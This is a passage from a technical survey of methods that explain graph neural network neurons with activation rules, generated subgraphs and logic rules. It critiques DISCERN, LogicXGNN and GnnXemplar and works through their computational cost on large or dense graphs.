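The measure gives a higher score to a description that misses nothing but is right only two times out of three than to one that is right nine times out of ten. The highest possible score depends on how often the rule fires. If it fires on a fraction *p* of the examples, a perfect description scores *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. For a rule that fires on 10% of the examples, the limit is 0.09.

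For graphs without node types, the method describes each node by four numbers: its degree, the number of triangles it belongs to, its clustering coefficient (the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are joined), and its betweenness (the fraction of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it). It also sums or averages these numbers over the node's neighbourhood, then searches for ranges of values that pick out the firing nodes.

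It worked well on BA-2Motifs, the artificial dataset of houses and five-node cycles. The six-neuron rule above occurs in 474 graphs that the model classifies as houses and 16 that it classifies as cycles. The best description, which scored 0.24, is a node with two neighbours that are not joined to each other, one of which belongs to a triangle. In a house, the only triangle is the roof, so this is a node on the floor.

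That score requires the rule to fire on 40% to 60% of the examples. A house has two floor nodes, and half of the 25-node graphs have no house, so floor nodes make up at most 4% of all nodes. The comparison must therefore have used a smaller, more balanced set, which the paper doesn't describe. A description that scores well on a balanced set can still fit many other nodes in the full graphs.

The description also mentions a triangle, which message passing can't detect. The neurons must be responding to something that accompanies the roof in these graphs, probably the degrees of nearby nodes. Betweenness causes a similar problem. The description of one rule for the cycle class requires a betweenness of exactly 0.0761, or 21/276. In a 25-node graph, this is the value for a cycle node next to the one that joins the cycle to the rest, since 21 of the 276 shortest paths between other nodes pass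 through it. The description picks out the right nodes, but the value would change if the graph had 30 nodes, and in a three-layer network a node receives information only from nodes within three steps of it. It makes sense to leave such properties out of the search, as with the base concepts earlier.

### Frequent subgraphs

Molecules have node types, so a small subgraph is a more natural description. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues adapted gSpan, an algorithm that finds frequent subgraphs by growing them one edge at a time. The positive examples are the neighbourhoods of the nodes where the rule fires, out to the distance the rule's layer can reach. The negative examples are graphs in which the rule never fires.

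Adding an edge to a subgraph never makes it occur in more examples, so the search can skip unpromising branches. At best, the larger subgraph still occurs in all the same positive examples and in none of the negative ones. If a subgraph occurs in 27 of the 40 positive examples above, no extension of it can score more than 0.27 × (1 − 0.4), or about 0.16. The published bounds are slightly looser but work the same way.

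For Mutagenicity, they kept the best subgraph for each rule if it scored above 0.1. Several match known toxicophores, the parts of a molecule that make it toxic:

- a nitrogen with two hydrogens, which is part of an aromatic amine
- a nitrogen with two oxygens, which is a nitro group
- six carbons that form part of a bay region or K-region, two features of fused-ring hydrocarbons.

The cut-off of 0.1 excludes some patterns no matter how well a subgraph describes them, because a rule that fires on less than 11% of the examples can't reach it.

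Some subgraphs were found for more than one rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the network has redundant neurons, that the rules describe the same fragment centred on different atoms, or that subgraphs are too crude to capture the difference between the rules. The second possibility would be easy to check by marking the atom where each rule fires.

All these subgraphs occur in real molecules. By contrast, only one of the 40 graphs that XGNN generated for the same model occurs in any molecule in the dataset. That graph, a carbon bonded to two carbons and a hydrogen, appears in 21,100 neighbourhoods, so it is hardly a distinctive sign of mutagenicity.

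The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that this step uses only the record of where the rule fired and never consults the model. If nitro groups in a dataset are nearly always attached to benzene rings, the best subgraph for a nitro rule could be part of the ring.

### DISCERN: building a graph to fit the rule

DISCERN does use the model. *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a search for a small graph whose central node has activations as close as possible to the rule. The paper writes the rule as a vector with a 1 for each neuron in the rule and a 0 for every other neuron, and caps the node's activations at 1 before comparing the two.

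They tried three measures of closeness. The cosine measures the angle between the two vectors. The cross-entropy sums the logarithms of the rule's neuron activations. The relative cross-entropy subtracts from that sum the highest cross-entropy that the same graph achieves for any other rule.

| Activations at the central node | Cosine | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.99 | −0.33 |
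| (1, 1, 1) | 0.82 | 0 |

Under cross-entropy, the node where every neuron fires scores best, because the measure does not count neurons outside the rule. The paper describes all the measures as penalising such neurons, but plain cross-entropy does not.

The search starts from a single node and adds one edge at a time, either between two existing nodes or to a new node of any common type. With six atoms and ten elements, there would be up to 96 possible moves, so DISCERN only allows edges that leave the inner part of the graph unchanged:

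- A new edge must not bring any existing node closer to the centre.
- An edge between two existing nodes must have at least one end in the outermost ring.
- A new node can attach only to the outermost ring or the one just inside it.

The graph therefore grows outward, which also avoids building the same graph in many different orders. It stops growing when it has more than six nodes or ten edges, or extends beyond the layer's reach.

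Monte Carlo tree search decides which partial graphs to explore. It completes a partial graph with random valid edges, scores the result, and credits that score to every partial graph on the way there. It then returns to the option with the highest value of

$$\frac{M}{n}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *M* is the total score collected from that option, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to its parent, and *c* is 0.5. For example, if one option has averaged 0.6 over 50 tries and another 0.5 over five, their values are 0.74 and 0.95. The search picks the second, because five tries are too few to dismiss it. With 5,000 rounds, DISCERN took 20 to 50 seconds per rule.

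A graph can fit a rule well and still be chemically absurd, so the score also includes a realism term. This term is higher if the graph's bonds join elements that are often bonded in the dataset, and if each atom has a typical number of neighbours for its element. A weight *β* sets the balance:

$$\text{score} = \beta \times \text{closeness} + (1-\beta)\times \text{realism}$$

By this formula, a higher *β* should make the graphs less realistic, but in the experiments it made them more realistic, so the code may apply the weights the other way round. The published scores don't fit the formula either. Realism is an average of log probabilities, so it can't be above zero. With *β* = 0.5 and the cosine, the score therefore can't exceed 0.5, but one example has a score of 1.6.

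### How well DISCERN's graphs fit

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared DISCERN with random graphs, frequent subgraphs, and XGNN++, a version of XGNN they adapted to optimise the same measures with the same number of model calls. The table gives the average distance between each graph's activations and the rule, so lower is better. For XGNN++, it shows the best of the three measures.

| Method | DD | AIDS | Mutagenicity | BBBP | PROTEINS | BA-2Motifs |
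|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCERN (cosine) | 3.11 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 3.15 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| Frequent subgraphs | 3.52 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.47 | – | – |
| XGNN++ | 4.09 | 3.97 | 4.46 | 4.15 | 5.15 | 5.58 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.63 | 4.34 | 5.32 | 6.59 |

DISCERN came closest on every dataset, but the distances don't show that its graphs activate the rules. These layers have 20 neurons, so a node where no neuron fires is at most √20, or 4.47, from any rule. DISCERN's average distance on BA-2Motifs is larger than that, probably because activations well above 1 count as errors even when the right neurons are firing. Counting how many of the graphs activate every neuron in their rule would be a clearer test.

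Realism was measured as the share of each generated graph that also occurs in a real one. Frequent subgraphs score highest by construction, since they come from real graphs. XGNN++ scored between 50% and 70%, and random graphs scored lower. DISCERN did better with either form of cross-entropy than with the cosine, but one of its Mutagenicity graphs contains a hydrogen with two bonds. If no hydrogen in the data has two bonds, the realism term should make this impossible, because it would include the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The code may replace zeros with a small number, which would allow such a graph.

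The choice of measure can also change which chemical structure is used to describe a rule. For one rule linked to mutagenicity, cross-entropy produced part of an amine group (NH₂), as the frequent-subgraph method did. Relative cross-entropy produced ammonia, and the cosine produced a vinylidene group, which has two carbons and no nitrogen. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that all of these are toxic or occur in toxic compounds, but a reader who saw only the vinylidene group would get a different idea of what the neurons detect.

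In their short paper, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues aim to find a subgraph "whose presence in an input graph triggers the rule". A subgraph that fits the rule well in isolation doesn't ensure this, because the surrounding atoms also affect the activations. Neuron 1 of the toy layer has weights of −1, 1 and 1 on carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Two nitrogens bonded only to each other give it an activation of 2. In an azo bridge, each nitrogen also has a carbon neighbour, and the activation falls to 1. In tetramethylhydrazine, each nitrogen has two carbon neighbours, and the activation is 0 even though the fragment is still present.

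Kamal and colleagues avoid impossible molecules by starting from a real one. They find the median of the graphs that activate a rule, meaning the graph with the smallest average distance to the others. The distance accounts for atom types and structure. They then remove one atom at a time as long as this improves the cosine. For one AIDS rule, this raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. To save time, they usually compute the median from only some of the graphs, which can change the result. In one Mutagenicity example, the true median contained a nitrogen atom that the approximate one lacked.

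### LogicXGNN: starting from shapes

Both approaches so far begin with a set of neurons and then look for a matching subgraph. *LogicXGNN* instead includes the subgraph's shape in the activation pattern from the start.

1. For each node, compute a hash of its neighbourhood, a short code that is the same for neighbourhoods of the same shape. The hash ignores node types.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the model's output from the pooled graph vectors. Keep the neurons it uses and their thresholds.
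3. At each node, record which of these neurons reach their thresholds.
4. Combine the hash and this record into a predicate, such as "shape X with neuron 2 active". A graph satisfies the predicate if at least one of its nodes does.
5. Train a second decision tree to predict the class from the predicates.
6. For predicates with the same shape but different activations, train another tree to find which node features separate them.

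The paper's example has five small graphs and a network with one layer and two neurons. Each node's features are its degree and a type, A or B. The first tree uses neuron 2 with a threshold of 0.18, which separates the two classes because the neuron's average activation is 0.125, 0.120 and 0.117 in the three graphs of class 0, and 0.295 and 0.272 in the two graphs of class 1. The shape of a node's neighbourhood in this example depends only on its degree, which gives six predicates.

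| Predicate | Degree | Neuron 2 | G1 (class 0) | G2 (class 0) | G3 (class 0) | G4 (class 1) | G5 (class 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | inactive | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| p2 | 1 | active | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| p3 | 2 | active | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| p4 | 3 | inactive | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| p5 | 4 | active | no | yes | no | no | no |
| p6 | 4 | inactive | no | no | no | no | yes |

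Only p3 matches the classes, so the second tree predicts class 1 if a graph satisfies p3 and class 0 otherwise. No other predicate has the same shape as p3, so the description of p3 doesn't need node features. The final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has degree 2.

The predicates p1 and p2 have the same shape. LogicXGNN tells them apart by training a small decision tree on the features of each node and its neighbour. The tree shows that neuron 2 is inactive at nodes of type A with one neighbour and active at those of type B.

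Larger neighbourhoods have several nodes, whose features need a consistent order. LogicXGNN groups nodes into orbits, which are sets of nodes that could trade places without changing the shape. In a nitro group, the nitrogen's three neighbours form one orbit if we ignore their elements. The features would then describe a nitrogen centre with one carbon and two oxygen neighbours, and a tree could learn a condition such as "at least two oxygens". Bonds can form orbits too. One predicate for BBBP requires at least one carbon–oxygen bond in a set of four if there is an oxygen in a certain position, and otherwise at least two such bonds and no carbon–nitrogen bond.

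The method sorts the orbits by size, degree and distance from the centre, and breaks ties by node number. Node numbers are arbitrary, so the order of tied orbits can differ between molecules. For example, a central atom may have two neighbours of degree two, one leading to a branch and the other to a straight chain. These neighbours are in different orbits that tie on size, degree and distance, so their features could swap columns from one molecule to another.

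The five-graph example also shows a problem with the hash. The published rule, "some node has degree 2", is the right one, because the network receives each node's degree as an input but can't detect triangles. "Contains a triangle" would fit the classes equally well, since both graphs in class 1 contain one and the other three are trees. However, *LogicXGNN* defines a neighbourhood as including any edges between the neighbours, which makes the shape in p3 a triangle. Under that definition, the degree-4 nodes in G2 and G5 would also need different hashes, because two of the node's neighbours in G5 are joined, but the example gives them the same one.

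The paper states that its shapes have the same expressive power as a standard GNN. This would be true if the hash used the computation tree described earlier. But a hash that includes edges between neighbours can distinguish a hexagon from two triangles, which no message-passing network can do, so an explanation could include a structure the model doesn't detect.

### Applying a graph's threshold to its nodes

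The third step of LogicXGNN takes a threshold chosen for graph averages and applies it to single nodes. If a graph's average reaches the threshold of 0.18, at least one of its nodes must too, but a node can reach it even when the graph's average does not. Node 4 in G1 has an activation of 0.2 and counts as active, although the average for G1 is 0.125. The same happens in G2 and G3, so all three graphs of class 0 contain an active node.

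The step also discards the number of active nodes, which affects the output of a model that averages. In G5, the two nodes of degree 2 have activations of 0.46 and 0.5. Suppose a larger graph has two such nodes and ten others with activations of 0.1. Its average activation is 1.96/12, or about 0.16, which is below the threshold, so the first tree would assign it to class 0, but the final rule would assign it to class 1 because it has a node of degree 2.

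The step makes even less sense for models that add up activations, like those of Xuanyuan and colleagues. A threshold for the total over 30 atoms could be far higher than any single atom's activation. Every node would then count as inactive, and the predicates would carry no information beyond shape. Choosing the thresholds from node activations and counting the nodes that satisfy each predicate would avoid both problems.

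The rules may still work in practice despite these objections. The second tree learns from whatever predicates it gets, and *LogicXGNN* measures data-grounded fidelity, which is how often the finished rules agree with the model on real graphs. But an "active" predicate doesn't necessarily mark a node that pushed the model towards its prediction.

### Realism, coverage and assumptions

*LogicXGNN* compares its subgraphs with those of two other rule-based methods on validity and coverage. GLGExplainer groups local explanations into concepts, and *GraphTrail*, by Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, translates a model's predictions into logical rules. Validity is the share of subgraphs that occur in real molecules, and coverage is the share of a class that the rules still classify correctly using only valid subgraphs.

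| Method | Validity: Mutagenicity | Validity: BBBP | Coverage: Mutagenicity, class 0 / 1 | Coverage: BBBP, class 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicXGNN | 100% | 100% | 80% / 83% | 48% / 98% |
| GraphTrail | 62% | 0% | 0% / 78% | 0% / 0% |
| GLGExplainer | 100% | no rules found | 6% / 75% | no rules found |

LogicXGNN takes its subgraphs from the training data, so its validity is 100% by design. GraphTrail's low validity comes at least partly from a programming error. Its code matches atoms to positions in the graph by their order in a list, and a comment in the code marks this as incorrect. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether GraphTrail's idea is sound. LogicXGNN's weakest figure is for class 0 of BBBP, where its rules cover fewer than half of the molecules.

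The subgraphs also vary from run to run. For LogicXGNN, 67% of the subgraphs for Mutagenicity and 60% for BBBP appeared in all three runs, compared with 38% and 20% for GraphTrail. Each run trained a new GNN, so part of the variation may come from differences between the networks.

Requiring an exact match in shape produces many predicates. In a test on 1,000 artificial graphs, they are numbered up to at least 4,495. A graph in this test belongs to class 1 if it contains at least two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. *LogicXGNN* reports recovering the full rule with a tree of depth ten, and parts of it at depth five. One of those parts, "wheel and grid", is doubtful because the printed rules predict class 1 whether or not the second of its two predicates is present. Longer rules are also hard to read. For example, one clause for IMDB-Binary lists ten patterns that must all be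 absent.

No experiment compares all three approaches on the same model, and only one of them has coverage figures like those above. The approaches differ mainly in their assumptions.

| | Subgroup discovery | DISCERN | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraphs are | parts of real graphs | generated, and sometimes impossible | parts of real graphs |
| Result | one description per activation rule | one graph per activation rule | rules that classify whole graphs |
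| Assumes that | what the firing nodes share is what makes the neurons fire | one small graph can stand for a rule, whatever surrounds it | a graph's thresholds also suit its nodes, and shape is a good basis for patterns |
| Likely mistake | naming something that merely occurs alongside the cause | naming a graph that no real molecule contains | naming a shape that the model can't detect |

The first two approaches complement each other. Frequent subgraphs can supply realistic candidates, and running each one through the model, alone and inside several real molecules, would show whether it activates the rule's neurons. Replacing individual atoms would then show which ones matter. This would also help with a limitation that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note in DISCERN, which has to give every node a specific type even if the neurons respond to only some of those types. They suggest adding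 a wildcard that can stand for any type.

Plantevit and Robardet, who helped develop INSIDE-GNN and DISCERN, have since developed LogiX-GIN with Ragno. LIRIS's *The DM2L team publishes at NeurIPS 2025* describes it as a GNN whose decisions can be read directly as logic rules. LogiX-GIN needs no separate grounding step and, like the concept networks discussed earlier, replaces an existing model instead of explaining it.

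## Working with large or dense graphs

Most experiments so far used graphs with a few dozen nodes. At that size, a program can score thousands of formulas on every node, and a reader can understand a drawing of the result. Adding nodes mainly increases the time and memory needed, but having many edges per node is a harder problem because it affects what counts as a pattern and whether it ever repeats.

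### The cost of a concept search

At each step of the beam search, the program compares every candidate formula with every neuron, at every threshold, node by node. The number of comparisons is

$$\text{cost per step} = N \times F \times T \times K$$

where *N* is the number of nodes in all the graphs, *F* the number of candidate formulas, *T* the number of thresholds and *K* the number of neurons. MUTAG has about 3,400 nodes. With the 1,200 candidates worked out earlier, ten thresholds and 64 neurons, one step takes about 2.6 billion comparisons. Reddit-Binary has about 859,000 nodes and needs 660 billion, and a graph of 2.4 million nodes needs 1.8 trillion.

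Xuanyuan and colleagues process small graphs quickly by scoring them all at once on a graphics card. They join the graphs' concept masks into one long list, do the same with the activations, and keep a third list of which graph each node belongs to. The table shows this for the nitro fragment and the ether, with the concept "is nitrogen or oxygen" and neuron 1 of the toy layer.

| | C | N | O | O | C | O | C |
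|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concept is true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron fires | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Scatter addition then sums the entries that share a graph number. It turns the "both" row into (3, 0) and the "either" row into (3, 1), so the overlap is 1 in the first graph and 0 in the second. Stacking all the candidates' masks into a matrix lets the same few operations score every candidate in every graph. Xuanyuan and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single desktop computer with an RTX 3080 graphics card.

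Memory becomes a limit before computation does. At four bytes per entry, a matrix of 1,200 masks takes 16 megabytes for MUTAG but 11.5 gigabytes for 2.4 million nodes, which is more than the 10 gigabytes on the standard RTX 3080. The published procedure also stacks a copy of the activations for each candidate. Processing the nodes in blocks and adding up the counts would solve this without any approximation. So would storing each mask entry as a single bit, which reduces the matrix to 0.36 gigabytes.

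Checking ten thresholds needn't take ten times the computation. A program can sort each neuron's activations once into eleven ranges, count how many of a concept's nodes fall into each range, and get the overlap at all ten thresholds by adding up the counts.

### Run times of the pattern searches

The running time of the search for activation rules is less predictable. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report the following times for INSIDE-GNN, which they wrote in Python and ran on a machine with a 4 GHz Xeon processor. Each node total is the number of graphs multiplied by their average size.

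| Dataset | Nodes in all graphs | Rules found | Seconds | Seconds per 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 25,000 | 20 | 180 | 7 |
| AIDS | 31,400 | 60 | 5,160 | 164 |
| BBBP | 39,500 | 60 | 6,000 | 152 |
| PROTEINS | 43,400 | 29 | 8,220 | 189 |
| Mutagenicity | 131,500 | 60 | 41,940 | 319 |
| DD | 313,000 | 47 | 212,400 | 679 |

AIDS has only 1.3 times as many nodes as BA-2Motifs but took 29 times as long. The search restarts after each rule, and AIDS has three times as many rules, but each rule still took about ten times as long. All six networks have 20 neurons per layer, so the number of possible sets is the same. The search can skip more of these sets in BA-2Motifs. The two shapes there probably activate clearly different neurons, so the search finds a high-scoring rule early and can skip most of the remaining sets.

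Large graphs make skipping harder, because a graph supports a rule if just one of its nodes activates all the neurons. Suppose each node has a 1% chance of activating a certain set, independently of the others. A graph of 25 nodes then has a 22% chance of supporting the set, and a graph of 268 nodes, the average in DD, has a 93% chance. Adding neurons to a set hardly reduces its support in such graphs. The upper bound therefore stays high and the search has to explore more branches, which may be why DD took 59 hours.

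INSIDE-GNN mines its rules only once per model. It then explains a prediction in 8 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 80 to 240 for GNNExplainer and 6 to 20 for PGExplainer. But in the time it took to mine the rules for Mutagenicity, GNNExplainer could have explained at least 175,000 molecules, 40 times as many as the dataset contains, so the mining is worthwhile only for someone who wants the rules themselves.

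*LogicXGNN* reports much shorter times, and reports running 10 to 100 times faster than two other methods that produce rules. The table gives times in seconds, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | LogicXGNN | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes (artificial) | 20 | 310 | 2,540 |
| IMDB-Binary | 20 | 330 | 1,070 |
| BBBP | 140 | 360 | 5,650 |
| NCI1 (molecules, anticancer activity) | 440 | 880 | 24,070 |
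| Mutagenicity | 610 | 730 | 20,050 |
| Reddit Threads | 4,040 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| Twitch Egos | 7,270 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| GitHub Stargazers | 12,170 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |

LogicXGNN is between 33 and about 130 times as fast as GraphTrail, which has to run the model many times. It is 1.2 to 17 times as fast as GLGExplainer, which runs PGExplainer on every graph, so the claimed speed-up holds for only one of the two methods. INSIDE-GNN wasn't part of the comparison. It took 69 times as long as LogicXGNN on Mutagenicity, but it ran on a different machine, with a different network, and searched three layers instead of one.

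The last three datasets are collections of social networks, where running time depends more on the size of the individual graphs than on their number. GitHub Stargazers has a sixteenth as many graphs as Reddit Threads but took three times as long. Its largest graph has 957 nodes, compared with 197 in Reddit Threads. LogicXGNN hashes the neighbourhood of every node, and the time for one hash grows with the number of layers multiplied by the total number of nodes and edges in the neighbourhood. With three layers, hashing a neighbourhood of ten atoms and ten bonds takes about 60 operations, while hashing one of 500 users and 20,000 connections takes about 60,000.

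*LogicXGNN* describes its memory use on these datasets as low, but the runs needed between 36 and 85 gigabytes. The rules also fit two of the datasets poorly. They agreed with the model on 87% of graphs in Reddit Threads, 65% in GitHub Stargazers and 60% in Twitch Egos, where always naming the same class would give 50%. (A separate log of the runs gives 55% to 58% for Twitch Egos.)

### What density breaks

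*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that the number of nodes within *k* steps grows roughly as the average number of neighbours to the power *k*. An atom with at most four bonds has at most 52 others within three steps, and usually far fewer. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) gives the example of a graph with 100,000 nodes, each with about 1,000 neighbours. Two steps could reach a million nodes if the neighbourhoods didn't overlap, so a two-layer network's receptive fields could cover the whole graph. If edges only join galaxies that are close together in space, two steps double the radius and reach only about 8,000 nodes. A network can train on the example graph in under an hour on one graphics card, but a pattern involving thousands of nodes is too large for a person to inspect.

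Large receptive fields probably also explain why the method of Xuanyuan and colleagues ran out of memory on three datasets in the comparison by Armgaan and colleagues. Armgaan and colleagues blame an exhaustive enumeration of activation patterns, but the method uses a beam search and does not enumerate them. A more likely cause is that they cut out each node's receptive field and treated it as a separate graph, which copies every node many times. The table shows the number of copies, estimated from the average number of neighbours.

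| Dataset | Nodes | Average neighbours | Layers | Nodes per receptive field | Nodes after cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper (cells of a game board) | 10,000 | 8 | 3 | 49 | 0.5 million | ran |
| Amazon-ratings (products bought together) | 24,492 | 7.6 | 3 | 390 | 9.5 million | ran |
| Questions (users of a question site) | 48,921 | 6.3 | 3 | 220 | 10.5 million | out of memory |
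| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 11,701 | 37 | 2 | 1,370 | 16 million | out of memory |
| ogbn-arxiv (research papers) | 169,343 | 14 | 3 | 2,440 | 410 million | out of memory |

These figures explain how WikiCS could fail when a graph with twice as many nodes succeeded, but they are too rough to explain why Amazon-ratings ran and Questions didn't. Overlapping neighbourhoods make the true numbers smaller, and a few very well-connected nodes make them larger.

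The concept search doesn't need the cutting. One pass of the network over the whole graph gives each node its activations, which for WikiCS makes 11,701 rows, about three and a half times as many as for MUTAG. Density doesn't make the concept masks slow to compute either. To compute nb-next-to(A), a program makes two passes over the edges, first marking every node with an A neighbour, then every node with a marked neighbour. The search over single neurons should therefore cope best with dense graphs of all the methods described so far, though a list of degree thresholds may reveal little about such graphs.

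Methods that rely on subgraphs suffer more, for three reasons.

If neighbourhoods are large and irregular, almost every node gets its own hash, because so many shapes are possible. There are 106 different trees with ten nodes but about 11.7 million different connected graphs. We can't learn anything about new graphs from a predicate that only one training node satisfies. Dense neighbourhoods can still repeat if they are regular. For example, actors who appeared in the same film are all joined to each other, and such a group has the same shape in every graph. Node features make the problem worse, since two Wikipedia articles described by 300 numbers each will almost never match exactly.

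**Matching becomes slow.** Checking whether a graph contains a given subgraph is hard in general, and a dense graph has many more places to check. A carbon atom with four neighbours is the centre of six two-leaf stars, while a user with 1,000 neighbours is the centre of 499,500 two-leaf stars and about 8 trillion five-leaf stars.

**Drawings become unreadable.** Armgaan and colleagues point out that even two steps around a node can take in hundreds or thousands of others.

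### Scoring a sample

Several techniques reduce computation by accepting some error. Only one, limiting the number of patterns, is part of a tested method for explaining neurons. The others come from work on training or on explaining whole predictions, and applying them to neurons is plausible but untested.

| Approximation | Error it introduces | Tested on neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a sample of nodes or graphs | random error, largest for rare concepts | no |
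| Keeping a limited number of patterns | loses rare patterns | yes |
| Using only some of each node's neighbours | changes the activations | no |
| Coarser hashes | gives different patterns the same name | no |
| Exemplars with text rules | describes whole vectors, not neurons | no |

The error from sampling nodes is easy to calculate for the pooled overlap score *J*, because it is a fraction of the union (the nodes where the neuron fires or the concept is true). If a random sample contains *m* nodes of the union, the estimate of *J* has a standard error of

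$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{m}}$$

Estimating a score of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.01 requires 2,500 nodes from the union. If the union makes up 10% of a graph with 2.4 million nodes, a sample of 25,000 nodes is enough. This reduces a step of the search from 1.8 trillion comparisons to 19 billion. If the union makes up only 0.1%, the sample would have to include 2.5 million nodes, which is more than the graph has. Sampling works well for common concepts but fails for the rare ones that may matter most. Sampling more nodes where the neuron fires would help, provided the calculation corrects for the oversampling.

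The search also picks the formula with the highest estimated score, which favours formulas whose scores are overestimated. Among 1,200 equally good formulas with independent errors, the winner's score would be about three standard errors too high. Rescoring the best 50 on all the nodes removes this bias and takes 4% as much computation as a full step.

Armgaan and colleagues prove a bound for a similar problem, estimating what share of nodes have a given node among their nearest neighbours. To be within *θ* of the true share with probability 1 − *δ*, it is enough to sample

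$$z \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)\,(2+\theta)}{\theta^2}$$

nodes, however large the graph is. The same bound applies to the overlap score if *z* counts only nodes in the union. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, it gives about 3,000 nodes for one formula and 8,800 for all 1,200 at once. The bound is cautious. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives 740 and 2,200.

Xuanyuan and colleagues average the score over graphs, so sampling whole graphs makes more sense for their version. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the scores across graphs divided by the square root of the number of graphs. With a standard deviation of 0.3, 900 graphs give a standard error of 0.01. Their pseudocode may already do something like this, since it scores the formulas of each length on a batch of training graphs, but they don't give the batch size.

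Sampling nodes is a bad idea for activation rules. If a rule fires on one node in a graph and the sample keeps 10% of the nodes, the graph has a 90% chance of dropping out of the rule's support. With five firing nodes, the chance is still 59%. Sampling whole graphs avoids this, but INSIDE-GNN's score sums information over graphs, so its minimum score of 10 would have to fall in proportion to the number of graphs kept.

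### Limiting the patterns

INSIDE-GNN, limited to ten rules per layer and class, has run even on DD's 268-node graphs. For ActiMine-GNN, Raj and Mileo choose the highest minimum support that still leaves 100 sets per layer, so a layer with many common patterns gets a higher threshold. They tested this only on datasets whose graphs average 25 nodes or fewer.

The threshold would cause trouble in larger graphs because support is measured as a share of nodes. A pattern that occurs at exactly one node of every graph has a support of 4% in BA-2Motifs but only 0.4% in DD, below the lowest threshold considered. The method would discard the pattern even though it occurs in every graph. Counting the graphs that contain a pattern, instead of the nodes, would fix this.

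Wide layers need a different shortcut, such as mining only the 20 neurons that affect the class scores most. This reduces the number of possible neuron sets from 2<sup>64</sup> to about a million, but a neuron left out for its small weight can't appear in any rule, even if it would have made a pattern easier to recognise.

### Shrinking the neighbourhoods

To train on very large graphs, programs often use a fixed number of randomly chosen neighbours for each node, or train on one part of the graph at a time. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* warns that this adds variance, which can slow or destabilise training. Using these methods during an explanation also changes the activations being explained. Suppose a neuron adds up a feature over 1,000 neighbours, ten of which have it, so the true sum is 10. If the program keeps ten neighbours at random and multiplies their sum by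 100 to compensate, the result is 0 about 90% of the time and usually 100 otherwise. The average is right, but in a concept search the neuron would appear inactive on most of the nodes where it should fire.

It is safer to compute the activations exactly, one layer at a time for the whole graph, and to simplify only the neighbourhoods used for descriptions. For example, a hash could cover one step instead of three, or treat all users with more than ten neighbours alike. More nodes would then share a hash, but some of them would activate the neuron and others wouldn't. Counting the nodes in unseen graphs whose hash also occurs in the training graphs would show whether the hash is too fine, and measuring how much the neuron's activation varies among nodes with the same hash would show whether it is too coarse.

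### Exemplars and text rules

GnnXemplar, by Armgaan and colleagues, uses typical nodes, called exemplars, instead of exact subgraphs. It describes in words what each exemplar has in common with the nodes it represents.

1. For each training node, find the five nodes with the most similar vectors among those in the same predicted class.
2. Count how often each node appears on the others' lists. A node that appears on many lists is typical.
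3. Pick exemplars one at a time, always taking the one that represents the most nodes not yet covered, until they cover 95%.
4. Give a language model summaries of nodes that an exemplar represents and of nodes that it doesn't. Ask for a short program that tells them apart.
5. Run the program, show the language model the mistakes, and repeat up to five times.
6. Have the language model put the program into words, and join the rules for each class with OR.

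Comparing every node with every other in the first step would be slow, so the method does this only for a sample. On WikiCS, using every node took 690 seconds, while a small sample took 0.7 seconds. Sampling 5% to 10% of the nodes was enough to nearly match the accuracy of using them all. For a fixed number of exemplars, the third step is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many nodes as the best possible choice.

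The main advantage for dense graphs is that a node's summary doesn't get longer when the node has more neighbours. Each summary contains the node's own features, the mix of predicted classes at each distance, and the average difference in each feature between the exemplar and the nodes at that distance.

Both parts of the method contributed to the previously reported 78% to 93% agreement with the model. Agreement fell when Armgaan and colleagues chose exemplars at random or asked the language model for a rule in a single attempt. On WikiCS, agreement was 72% with one similar node, 78% with five and 69% with 100.

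Some of these results are less impressive than they look. In Minesweeper, 20% of the cells contain mines, so always answering "no mine" is right 80% of the time. The model's accuracy was also 80%, so it may have learned little that needs explaining. The rules can also be circular, because they may refer to the model's own predictions for neighbouring nodes. A rule that assigns a paper to "neural networks" if its neighbours are in that class does not explain how the model classified the neighbours.

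That kind of rule can still reveal a model's mistake. In the Questions dataset, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule described inactive users as connected to other inactive users. Armgaan and colleagues checked the predictions and found that the model was wrongly labelling the active neighbours as inactive, so the rule matched the model's predictions even though it didn't match the data.

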